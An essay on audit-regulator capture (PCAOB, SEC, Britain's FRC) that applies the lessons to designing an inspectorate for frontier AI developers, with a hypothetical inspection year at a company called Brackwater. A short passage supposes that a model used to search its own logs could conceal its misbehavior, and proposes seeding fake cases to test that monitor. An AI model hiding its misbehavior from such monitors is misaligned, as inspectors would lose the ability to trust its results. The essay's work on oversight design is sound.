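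A separate worry is that inspectors who want a job at Marlow Reed will go easy on it before they leave. The evidence for this is weak. Firms hired more inspectors after bad reports, which if anything rewards inspectors as a group for finding problems. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2024) suggests that senior regulators who hope for private jobs regulate more actively, to show how competent they are. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes research on whether the SEC's enforcement staff go easy on future employers as inconclusive. Still, a reward for finding problems could encourage inspectors to make their requirements hard to understand, since that makes people who understand them more valuable.

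### From the audit firms to the regulator

The evidence of bias is better for people who move from audit firms to the regulator. In November 2019, more than 40% of PCAOB employees appeared to have worked for the Big Four, according to *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group. It's hard to see how a regulator could avoid such hiring entirely. NACD's *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door Between the SEC and Public Accounting*, written by a former visiting fellow at the SEC, points out that the six largest firms audit more than 90% of the country's major listed companies, so most people with the right experience have worked for one of them.

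*Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) tested whether having worked at an audit firm affects the judgement of the SEC's staff accountants, who review companies' published accounts. If a former Marlow Reed auditor joins the SEC and reviews the accounts of Tilden, a Marlow Reed client, criticizing them would imply that Marlow Reed had missed something.

McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes a study of 14 years of employment records for more than 250 reviewers, 76% of whom had a connection to a Big Four firm. In the study, teams without a reviewer from the company's audit firm caught errors in the accounts 32% of the time, compared with 16% to 19% for teams with one. The connected reviewers also asked fewer questions and pressed companies less to correct their filings.

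Toynbee suspects that the bias is unconscious. It was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade, which fits the idea that old loyalties weaken with time. The SEC didn't assign reviewers at random, so some of the gap could be due to differences between the companies. The study also didn't cover PCAOB inspectors, who judge the audit itself. An inspector judging a former employer's work would have an even more direct conflict, though the PCAOB could avoid this by assigning someone else.

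The SEC seemed to avoid these conflicts for only a year. In their first year, reviewers had a 3% chance of being assigned a company that their former employer had audited, but the chance rose to 25% in their second year. With four big firms of similar size, 25% is roughly what you would expect if the SEC ignored the connection. A longer ban looks practical because a reviewer barred from one firm's clients could still review those of the other three. However, Toynbee warns that a fixed cutoff might be hard to manage with limited staff.

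Firms can also influence a regulator through private access. Fortune (2019) reported that two PCAOB board members had met privately with KPMG's partner in charge of audit quality. POGO found that such meetings gave KPMG's leaders a preview of questions they would later face from the full board. These meetings are stronger evidence of capture than any hiring figure, because they gave the firm a benefit that the public didn't know about. But proving capture would also require showing that the board treated KPMG more gently as a result.

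### Who pays for the PCAOB, and who controls it

Tilden helps pay for the PCAOB, even though the PCAOB inspects Marlow Reed. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from an "accounting support fee" on listed companies and brokerage firms. The fee totals $306 million for 2026, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). Split among more than 8,400 listed companies, that averages about $33,000 each, which is presumably small next to what most of them pay their auditors.

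The fee makes it hard to capture the inspector through its funding. Marlow Reed can't threaten to withhold money after a bad report, and neither can Tilden, because the law requires Tilden to pay. Congress also doesn't vote on the money each year.

But the SEC controls almost everything else. It approves the PCAOB's budget and standards, and appoints its five board members. Originally, it could remove a member only for good cause, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection because it left the president with too little control over people exercising government power. The SEC also uses the budget to supervise the board more closely. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* reports that the SEC's approval order says it expects written updates and policy meetings every quarter.

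The law gives the industry some presence on the board by reserving two of the five seats for accountants. James Doty, a former chairman, objected in POGO's *Captured* that this "puts them one vote away from domination". He thought the board could get its accounting expertise from its staff. But the law reserves the other three seats for people who aren't accountants, so the profession can't fill a majority by itself.

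The PCAOB is therefore well protected from the firms it inspects, but not from the SEC. An industry that wanted a more lenient inspector might do better to lobby the SEC than the PCAOB, so people who worry about capture have to watch both.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the new administration, had also recommended abolishing the board.

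The SEC then used its existing powers. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left in July 2025, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026). The SEC has since replaced every other member except George Botic. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired Ernst & Young auditor, and another new member, Steven Laughton, came from the PCAOB's senior staff.

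In December 2025, the PCAOB's outgoing board cut its budget for 2026 by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817. It also cut the chair's pay by 52%, from $672,676 to about $323,000, and other members' by 42%. The board had at first proposed a 20% pay cut, according to *PCAOB Budget* (2026), a post on a legal blog. In November 2026, the new board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). This budget, which the SEC still has to approve, is another 3% cut, which seems mild after reports in May that the SEC was pressing for deep cuts.

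The PCAOB also brought fewer disciplinary actions against auditors, 37 in 2025 compared with 51 in 2024, and its fines halved to $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board had finalized most of the 37 before Williams left, but that doesn't by itself show that enforcement slowed after her departure, because more than half the year had passed by then. 2024 was also an unusually tough year to compare with. The 2025 fines were still above the average for 2020 to 2024, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

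In May 2026 the PCAOB's new board also launched the Inspections Modernization Council, a group of outsiders who advise it on how to change inspections. The PCAOB named 12 members, including people from Ford, Instacart, an investors' network and Canada's audit regulator. At least three work for audit firms or their affiliates, including Grant Thornton, but none works for the Big Four. A council like this could help audit firms capture the regulator if its advice were secret and the board usually followed it. So far it looks more like ordinary consultation, and the PCAOB has published some of the material the council discussed.

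The treatment of investors is more worrying. In June, the board announced a new process for firms to consult its staff about applying its standards (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026*, 2026). In August, Cohn reported that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, which would remove one way for investors to reach the staff (*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). Helping firms understand the rules is reasonable, and a separate Investor Advisory Group still meets.

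### Correction, political control or capture?

The SEC says it is correcting a regulator that had become too expensive and burdensome. In Atkins (2026), *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, the SEC chairman says the support fee functions like a tax on companies and calls the SEC's oversight a crucial check on the board's power over audit firms. Atkins voted against the PCAOB's budget in 2007 because of its members' salaries, so his objection is long-standing. Logothetis says the aim is to "get back to the basics" of rigorous, honest and consistent audits.

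A former PCAOB board member makes the fullest case for reform in *Regulation*, a magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The article says that the PCAOB's budget grew by 40% in four years, overtaking the budget of the agency that regulates the American derivatives market. The chair is also the chief executive and is the only person who can call a board meeting, which investors often dislike in companies. About 27% of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor breaches such as late forms, although these produced only 6% of the fines. The former board member also agrees with auditors who complain that inspections encourage box-ticking.

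The author would prefer Congress to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC within three years. Failing that, the board could separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, inspect fewer audits at firms with good quality-control systems, and let a professional group of accountants draft standards. The SEC could also take over enforcement.

A board whose members can't call a meeting is poorly placed to check its chair, whoever holds the job. The claim that the PCAOB has practically unlimited money is less persuasive, since the SEC got it to cut its budget and halve its chair's pay without any new law. The proposal on standards would also give the profession back some of the influence it had before 2002, though the article calls for drafters without conflicts of interest.

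In *Twenty Years, Forty %?*, Peirce (2023), then an SEC commissioner, raised a different doubt by asking what the PCAOB had achieved if its inspectors were still finding deficiencies in about 40% of audits after 20 years. Replying that a high rate shows why inspections are needed doesn't settle the question, because no rate could count against a regulator that treats both high and low rates as proof of its value.

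Critics see a regulator under pressure to leave big firms alone. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer who wrote the CLS Blue Sky Blog post on the Big Four's sudden fall in deficiencies, also asks about conflicts of interest. Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all came from Ernst & Young, the firm whose results improved the most. The chief accountant can rule on firms' appeals against inspection findings. Kramer says it isn't publicly known whether any of them stepped aside from decisions about their old firm, and that the PCAOB's ethics rules aren't entirely clear about whether they had to.

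Kara Stein, then a board member, worried more about losing skilled people. In remarks the PCAOB published, Stein said the board had over 500 experienced inspectors and that the law calls for pay comparable to the private sector. The effects of cutting that pay might not be known for years. There were already signs of delay in the spring. Ellis (2026), in *It’s almost June. When will the PCAOB publish another Canadian audit inspection*, noted that the board hadn't published a report on any Canadian firm since November. The change of board members could explain some of the delay.

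These events are best described as lawful political control. The SEC acted mostly in the open, after an election, using powers that Congress gave it. Audit firms did get several things they wanted. They had objected to Williams's plans to make auditors do more to detect fraud and illegal acts, and in February 2025 the board withdrew a rule on publishing statistics about firms and their audits. Many of the largest firms had opposed that rule, according to CPA Practice Advisor. But nobody has shown that the firms caused the overhaul, and the SEC chairman, who has held similar views since 2007, may not have needed persuading.

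Some recent decisions are also evidence against capture. In November 2026, the board proposed a permanent programme for inspecting the auditors of brokerage firms and created five specialized enforcement units. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that one unit covers the global network firms, which include the Big Four. Because a unit is easy to create, the cases it brings will be better evidence of the board's independence than its creation.

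The new strategy focuses enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That could be a sensible correction after years of cases about late forms. But if the board applied it strictly, it would ignore an auditor who skipped five warehouses and happened to cause no damage. Outsiders can't test whether the board has corrected overreach or become too lenient, because the cases it declined to bring are secret.

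### Britain's unfinished reform

Britain's government, by contrast, wanted a stronger audit regulator but didn't create one. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, ministers asked Sir John Kingman, a former Treasury official, to review the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). His report that December recommended replacing it with an Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, with powers set out in law and answerable to Parliament. He also wanted a compulsory levy instead of voluntary funding, and more open recruitment to the regulator's board, to make it less dependent on the people it oversees.

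Successive governments promised to create the new authority, but in January 2026 ministers dropped the planned audit reform bill. They said they still wanted to give the FRC a firmer legal basis when Parliament had time. The FRC therefore continues to inspect audits eight years after the review proposed to replace it.

The comparison with the United States suggests that legal powers do not guarantee a tough inspector. The PCAOB has had compulsory funding and strong legal powers since 2002, yet the FRC tells the public more about what it finds. However, the FRC's weaker legal position may make it more reliant on the firms' cooperation.

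### An AI inspectorate that hires from developers

Suppose a government sets up an inspectorate for frontier AI with 30 technical staff. Few people outside the developers know how to judge a test of a model's hacking skills, so the inspectorate hires 24 of the 30 from six developers, four from each. The developers pay four times as much as the inspectorate, and inspectors stay for two years on average.

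One inspector, Hollis, used to work on Brackwater's test team. In her second year in the job, she reviews Osprey, Brackwater's latest model, and finds nothing serious. She had 300 million records of Osprey's behavior to search, and the only tool that could search them in time belongs to Brackwater and runs on Osprey itself.

This isn't enough to establish capture. Brackwater hasn't done anything to influence Hollis, and Osprey may be fine. The evidence would be much stronger if her draft had listed three serious problems, Brackwater had phoned her director, and the final report had listed none. Even then, someone independent would need to read the file and decide whether the three findings were sound, because Brackwater might have called to point out a real mistake.

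Hollis's experience is valuable because she knows that managers at Brackwater dismiss warnings, so she asks to see those warnings, which an outsider might not think to do. But she may also be too ready to believe her old colleagues. Pairing her with someone from another company might not help much, because in the SEC study whole teams did worse when they included one connected reviewer. It would probably be better for Hollis to tell her fellow inspectors where to look and let them judge what they find. If every inspector stayed away from their former employer, each developer would still have 26 people available to inspect it.

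If the inspector still owns shares in Brackwater, keeping her away from its models isn't enough, because a harsh report on a rival could raise the value of her shares. She would have to sell them before she started the job.

Higher pay could make an AI inspectorate more independent by persuading inspectors to stay. The bias at the SEC was strongest in people's first three to five years. If inspectors left after two years, they would leave before it faded, and the inspectorate would always consist mostly of people who still had their old loyalties. The PCAOB can pay its inspectors something like what auditors earn, but matching AI developers' salaries would require a far larger budget per person, and politicians may find those salaries even harder to defend than the PCAOB's.

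Hollis may also want to return to Brackwater. The audit evidence suggests that this wouldn't necessarily make her lenient, since Brackwater might value a tough inspector more than a gentle one. The danger is that she would take knowledge of the inspectorate with her, especially if she knows its unused test questions.

Relying on Brackwater's tool is a different problem, because it could mislead even an inspector with no ties to the company. Osprey may fail to recognize its own misbehavior, or may conceal it. A colleague could test the tool by hiding 50 invented examples of misbehavior among the records, without telling Brackwater. If the tool found 48, Hollis would have some reason to trust her clean result, at least for the kinds of misbehavior her colleague had thought of. If it found 20, the result would mean very little. She could also have another company's model search a sample of the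 records for misbehavior that Osprey had missed.

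## Design choices for inspecting AI developers

The founders of an AI inspectorate have to decide what it inspects, how fast it works, what it publishes and who works there. The table gives a recommendation for each main choice. "Audit evidence" means that research on audit firms supports the recommendation, though AI developers may respond differently. "Argument" means that nobody has really tested it.

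| Choice and options | Recommendation | Rests on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to inspect: developers, evaluators or both | Developers, plus any evaluator whose work the inspectors use | Audit evidence, moderate | Scarce experts on a public payroll |
| Standard: the developer's framework, common rules or the inspectors' judgement | All three, with few common rules | Argument | Disputes over how much evidence is enough |
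| Level: single releases, the whole system or both | Every major release file, plus tests of a few controls in operation | Audit evidence, moderate | Inspectors' time |
| Selection and notice: by risk or at random, announced or not | In-depth reviews of both kinds, and a few requests without notice | Audit evidence for random picks, moderate; argument for surprise | Some reviews that find nothing |
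| Process and outcome findings: together or apart | Apart, with any link between them explained | Audit evidence, moderate | Longer reports |
| Severity: no grades, three or more | Three grades, and a fourth for possible catastrophes | Argument | Inspectors can hide leniency in a grade |
| Correction: one deadline or several, judged by the company or the inspectors | Days for dangerous faults, the next major release for other serious ones; inspectors judge | Argument | Delayed releases |
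| Publication: nothing, a summary or full findings | Named findings within about two months, minus details that help attackers | Audit evidence, moderate | Lawsuits and less candour |
| Appeals: none, to the inspectorate or to outsiders | An outside panel that rules within three weeks | Argument | Rushed rulings |
| Inspectors: pay, funding and cooling-off periods | High pay, a compulsory levy, and a five-year ban on judging a former employer | Audit evidence for the ban, moderate; argument for the rest | Salaries |
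| Developers' staff: company permission or a legal right to talk | A legal right to talk to inspectors in private | Argument | More people who could leak secrets |

Five of the eleven recommendations, including those on deadlines and severity grades, are supported only by argument. A legislature should leave these to rules that the inspectorate can revise every year. The ban on inspectors judging a former employer is safer to write into law.

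### Proposals for checking safety frameworks

Several recent proposals focus narrowly on checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls this a compliance review and distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. If Brackwater's framework requires a test on simulated power grids, a compliance reviewer checks that Brackwater ran it, and an adequacy reviewer assesses whether the test is any good.

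One proposal offers a range of options to companies that volunteer for review. In the cheapest, a Big Four accounting firm reads organization charts, board minutes and public statements. The company announces that a review took place and delays nothing. In the most thorough, the accounting firm brings in AI specialists, who also interview staff and examine logs and models. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in key areas.

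A review that only checked documents would probably have missed the problem with Heron, the model that Brackwater retrained after testing, because Brackwater had a committee, a policy and a signed form. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such documents give limited assurance, but think a first review could reasonably start with them. The danger is that the public will hear "independent review" and assume it was thorough.

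In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require compliance audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that from January 1, 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually. It adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger penalty is less than 0.6% of such a company's revenue, so a company that expects a bad audit to delay a launch might prefer paying the penalty to being audited.

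Stan reports that each company in the White House accord will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. The companies' minimum standards for technical controls are due the same day, so a committee could be reviewing compliance with standards set that day.

Homewood and colleagues agree on a lot with Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the four assurance levels, and with Gomez and colleagues, who proposed internal audit teams. All three papers propose letting reviewers see confidential records and talk to staff, giving the board detailed findings, and timing some checks to events such as releases. The papers are not independent, because Homewood also co-wrote the Brundage paper and advised on the Gomez paper.

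The proposals differ over which standards a reviewer should apply. Homewood and colleagues would judge a company only against its own framework, while Brundage and colleagues would also judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. The proposals also differ over who has final authority. In one of Homewood and colleagues' options, the company delays a release only over findings it agrees with. Brundage and colleagues want a PCAOB-style body to supervise the auditors, with many of its board members drawn from outside the AI and auditing industries. None of the three proposals would have government inspectors do the routine work.

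### Whom to inspect, and against what

The audit evidence favors inspecting the developer directly. Audit firms improved when public inspectors read their files, while firms that chose their own reviewers got more favorable reviews. The state should still inspect any evaluator whose results it uses. It could have a second evaluator with the same access redo part of the work, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

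Outside firms that help a developer with testing should be classed separately from those that inspect it. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, notes that outsiders sometimes design a specialized test because the developer lacks the expertise. This help is useful, but a firm that designed Brackwater's grid test shouldn't later inspect it.

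A serious objection to direct inspection is that one government office would hold every developer's secrets, making it a tempting target for spies. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Inspectors could reduce the risk by working on site with Brackwater's machines, but then Brackwater could watch their tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues describe a possible answer, a secure computing environment that hides the model from the testers and the test from the developer. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one, though only on small systems that weren't in real use. Until it works on large ones, inspectors will have to assume that any test they run at Brackwater can't be reused.

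Inspectors should check whether Brackwater followed its own framework, whether it met a few common rules, and whether its evidence supports what it told people. The common rules could require every developer to keep records made at the time and to test the version it releases. The rules should specify little about which tests to run. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what the assessors want. A law that named a particular test could also outlast the test's usefulness.

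Developers can fairly object that judging evidence without settled standards invites second-guessing. Inspectors can limit this by quoting the claim they think the evidence fails to support. They would find little to fault if Brackwater said only that it ran a test once, but Brackwater would need more evidence to say that the model is safe.

Some safety frameworks are too vague for a developer to violate. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers point out any commitment that needs a clearer definition. An inspectorate should publish a list of these commitments, because otherwise developers with vaguer frameworks would get better reports.

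### What to examine, and when to ask

An inspector could turn each promise in a framework into controls and check them off. For example, Homewood and colleagues give controls for keeping a safety case (a written argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release, including a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. But confirming that the meeting took place doesn't show whether anyone raised a problem. In auditing, findings about how people did the work had a clearer link to bad audits than findings about how the firm was organized. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their time on what happened after the meeting.

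Inspectors can read the file for every major release, but in-depth reviews, in which they rerun tests and interview the people involved, take longer. They should choose some releases for in-depth review based on risk and at least one at random, because audit partners got good at predicting which of their files inspectors would read. The random draw should include minor updates, because the developer decides which updates count as minor.

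Homewood and colleagues warn that regularly scheduled reviews can lead to "review-time behavior", in which staff are careful only when reviewers are due. They see an advantage in reviewing at each release, because carelessness is most dangerous then. But Brackwater's managers dismissed warnings all year, so reviewers should also make some requests without notice.

Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections for their highest assurance level, which isn't feasible yet. That seems too cautious for simple requests. An inspector can ask a developer to send a list of dismissed warnings by the end of the day without making a surprise visit to a data center. The request could still come two weeks before a launch and pull the safety team away from more important work, so inspectors should ask only for things a developer can export in an hour or two.

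If Brackwater refuses access without a good reason, inspectors should assume that what they would have found was unfavorable. Brundage and colleagues propose this, and financial auditors already do something similar.

### Reporting and grading findings

The first requirement for the assessment method in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) is that it cover both process and outcomes. Inspectors should also report the two separately. Otherwise, readers might think a year without harm excuses a skipped test. When a developer missed a problem because it skipped work, inspectors should state that link beside both findings, since audit clients reacted more to findings that made such a link.

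The three grades proposed by PCAOB staff would be mostly adequate, with a fourth added for failures that could contribute to a catastrophe, even if that is unlikely. To make it harder for inspectors to be lenient without anyone noticing, two of them could grade each finding independently, and the inspectorate could publish how often they disagree. If they disagree half the time, the grades are too unreliable to use.

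### Corrections, publication and appeals

PCAOB staff have suggested more contact during the 12 months that audit firms have to correct problems, with a call in the first month, a discussion of the cause after three to six months, and one of the planned fix after six to nine. More contact is a good idea, but on this schedule an AI developer could release another major model or two before describing its planned fix.

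Brackwater should have to fix a dangerous fault in a model that people are using within days. It should correct other serious failures before its next major release, and the inspectors should rule on each correction within two weeks of receiving it. If the ruling is late, the release should go ahead, because otherwise the inspectors could block it by doing nothing.

Holding back a release gives a company a strong reason to fix problems, but Homewood and colleagues expect that companies eager to launch may settle for inadequate corrections. The inspectors should therefore judge each correction themselves, and should test it instead of reading about it. Holding back a release by mistake can badly hurt a company in a race, where a month can matter a lot, so inspectors should use this power only for the top two grades.

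Investors reacted to audit findings only when they could link them to a company, and they reacted more strongly when the findings were recent. This favors naming developers and publishing quickly. Companies will object that staff speak more freely when a review stays private, and Homewood and colleagues agree that secrecy has this benefit. Inspectors can get some of the same benefit by leaving employees' names out of their reports.

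Audit inspections offer little evidence about how appeals should work. A small panel with no ties to the inspectorate or the developers could hear them. If the panel had not ruled by the scheduled publication date, the inspectors would still publish the finding and mark it as disputed. A developer that later won its appeal would have suffered some unfair publicity, so the inspectorate should announce the withdrawal of a finding as prominently as it announced the finding.

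### Inspectors and insiders

Evidence from the SEC supports barring inspectors from inspecting their former employers. SEC review teams caught far fewer errors when they included someone who used to work for the company's audit firm. The bias was strongest in the first three to five years after the reviewer left the firm, so a five-year ban is sensible. Brundage and colleagues would still let former employees join an audit as specialists with a narrow technical task, but not lead it.

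The evidence is weaker for barring inspectors from later taking jobs at developers, and a long ban would put off good recruits. A shorter ban, lasting until the inspectorate has replaced the test questions the departing inspector knows, would deal with the clearest danger.

Brundage and colleagues guess, with "very high uncertainty", that their two most thorough kinds of audit could cost several million dollars a year per company. At $5 million each, auditing six developers would cost $30 million a year, about 8% of the PCAOB's 2026 budget. A levy on developers could easily cover that, but paying civil servants as much as AI companies pay would be harder politically.

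Homewood and colleagues list several reasons why developers' employees keep quiet. They fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about confidentiality agreements, and may gain financially if the model ships. A law can void any confidentiality clause that stops an employee from discussing safety with an inspector. Such a law might have prevented some of the confusion over what OpenAI's researchers could tell METR, if it had also covered private evaluators.

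Retaliation is harder to prevent, because managers can often guess who talked. Inspectors can make this more difficult by interviewing more people than they need and choosing some at random. But every interview adds another chance of a leak, and companies can fairly complain if an inspector's notes are stored on an ordinary laptop.

### One year at Brackwater

Suppose a country adopts all of this. In January, the inspectors tell Brackwater that they will look at attacks on power grids, the theft of models, and how staff handle safety warnings. They don't say which tests they will rerun. They can already read the company's log of tests and approvals, which staff can add to but not edit. Hollis, an inspector who used to work at Brackwater, tells her colleagues where to look and takes no further part in the inspection.

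On February 10, Brackwater releases Kestrel, a major new model. Kestrel completed nine of the 40 simulated grid attacks, one short of the threshold for adding a filter, so it has none. Brackwater's safety summary describes Kestrel as "well below" the threshold. The inspectors pick Kestrel for an in-depth review because its score was so close to the threshold.

On March 3, the inspectors issue a draft finding that Brackwater lacked enough evidence that Kestrel was below the threshold. A model with a one-in-four chance of completing each attack, exactly the threshold rate, would still score nine or lower about 44% of the time. Brackwater replies that its framework requires one run, and that Kestrel's score of nine is below the threshold of ten. The inspectors keep the finding and grade it a failure, and Brackwater appeals.

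The panel rules on April 9 that Brackwater did follow its framework, but that a single score of nine can't support the words "well below". It reduces the grade to "improvement required". By then the inspectors have run the test four more times, and Kestrel has completed 8, 11, 9 and 12 attacks. Kestrel averages 9.8 over all five runs, so it may be just under the threshold. The finding stands anyway, because Brackwater didn't know that in February. The inspectors publish the finding on April 14, and Brackwater corrects the summary and adds the filter.

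The random pick matters more. On April 13, the inspectors draw at random one of Brackwater's other 18 releases since January and get a minor update to Osprey, an older model that can break into a simulated grid. The update was meant to make Osprey cheaper to run, so an engineer had also replaced its filter with an untested smaller one. The inspectors send 200 requests for help with grid attacks. The old filter lets 4 through and the new one 31.

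The inspectors now have a process finding, that nobody tested the filter, and an outcome finding, that it doesn't work. One inspector grades the outcome a failure and the other a possible catastrophe. A third inspector decides on the higher grade. Brackwater restores the old filter on April 19, two days after hearing about the problem.

The developer also has to stop this from happening again before it releases its next major model, Harrier, planned for June 1. On May 8 it submits the records of a two-hour course and a new policy that tells engineers to consider whether a change affects a safeguard. The inspectors look at the next six changes to filters and find that nobody ran a test for four of them.

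The inspectors reject the correction on May 22. Brackwater is furious because everyone attended the course. Its second attempt is software that blocks any release with an untested filter. The inspectors submit ten dummy changes and the software stops all ten, so they accept the correction on June 29. Harrier comes out four weeks late.

In August, the inspectors check a control that Brackwater introduced after the trouble with Heron. If a model has changed since its last test, only the head of safety can dismiss the resulting warning, and must record a reason. One morning, without notice, the inspectors ask for every warning dismissed since January. All 14 have a reason, but the log shows that the head of safety entered five of the reasons that afternoon, after the inspectors had asked for them.

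The inspectors interview 12 people, most of them chosen at random. One says that the head of safety had been using a phone to dismiss warnings and meant to fill in the reasons later. This explanation makes the missing reasons look less suspicious, but the control still failed in five of 14 cases.

The yearly report comes out in December. Its main table looks like this:

| Finding | Kind | Grade | Status |
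|---|---|---|---|
| One test run didn't support the claim about Kestrel | Process | Improvement required | Reduced on appeal, then corrected |
| Nobody tested Osprey's new filter | Process | Failure | First correction rejected, second accepted |
| The new filter let through 31 of 200 dangerous requests | Outcome | Possible catastrophe | Corrected in two days |
| The head of safety wrote 5 of 14 reasons after inspectors asked | Process | Failure | Open |

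The report also says that the inspectors are withholding one security finding until Brackwater fixes the problem. It lists what they didn't examine, including biological weapons. It says that the conclusions about Kestrel cover only the version they tested and lapse when Brackwater retrains it. The inspectors send a full copy directly to the company's board.

### The same year on the audit calendar

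The table below shows the steps the inspectors would have taken under the PCAOB's timetable, treating Kestrel's release as the end of the financial year. The last column assumes a new major model every 110 days, the estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite.

| Step | At Brackwater | On the audit calendar | Newer major models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors start work | The same day | 3 months | 0 |
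| The public reads the first findings | 9 weeks | 18 months | About 5 |
| Time to correct a system problem runs out | At the next major release | 27 months | About 7 |
| The regulator judges the correction | Within 2 weeks of receiving it | 31 to 63 months | About 8 to 17 |

If inspections had followed the audit calendar, hardly anyone would still have been using Kestrel by the time inspectors reported their findings about it. The weak filter on Osprey could have stayed in place for months before an inspector looked at it.

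Three weeks is a short time to examine a frontier model, but PCAOB inspectors spend only about a week on the fieldwork for an audit. Most of the 18 months goes to waiting, drafting, replying and deciding, and an AI inspectorate can cut much of that without examining less evidence. PCAOB staff are considering whether to issue the public and nonpublic parts of a report on different dates. An AI inspectorate can go further by publishing findings on each release within weeks and keeping the yearly report for problems with the developer's overall safety processes.

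Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Shorter deadlines won't fix outdated tests, so inspectors would need to spend part of each year building new ones, when they have no release to inspect.
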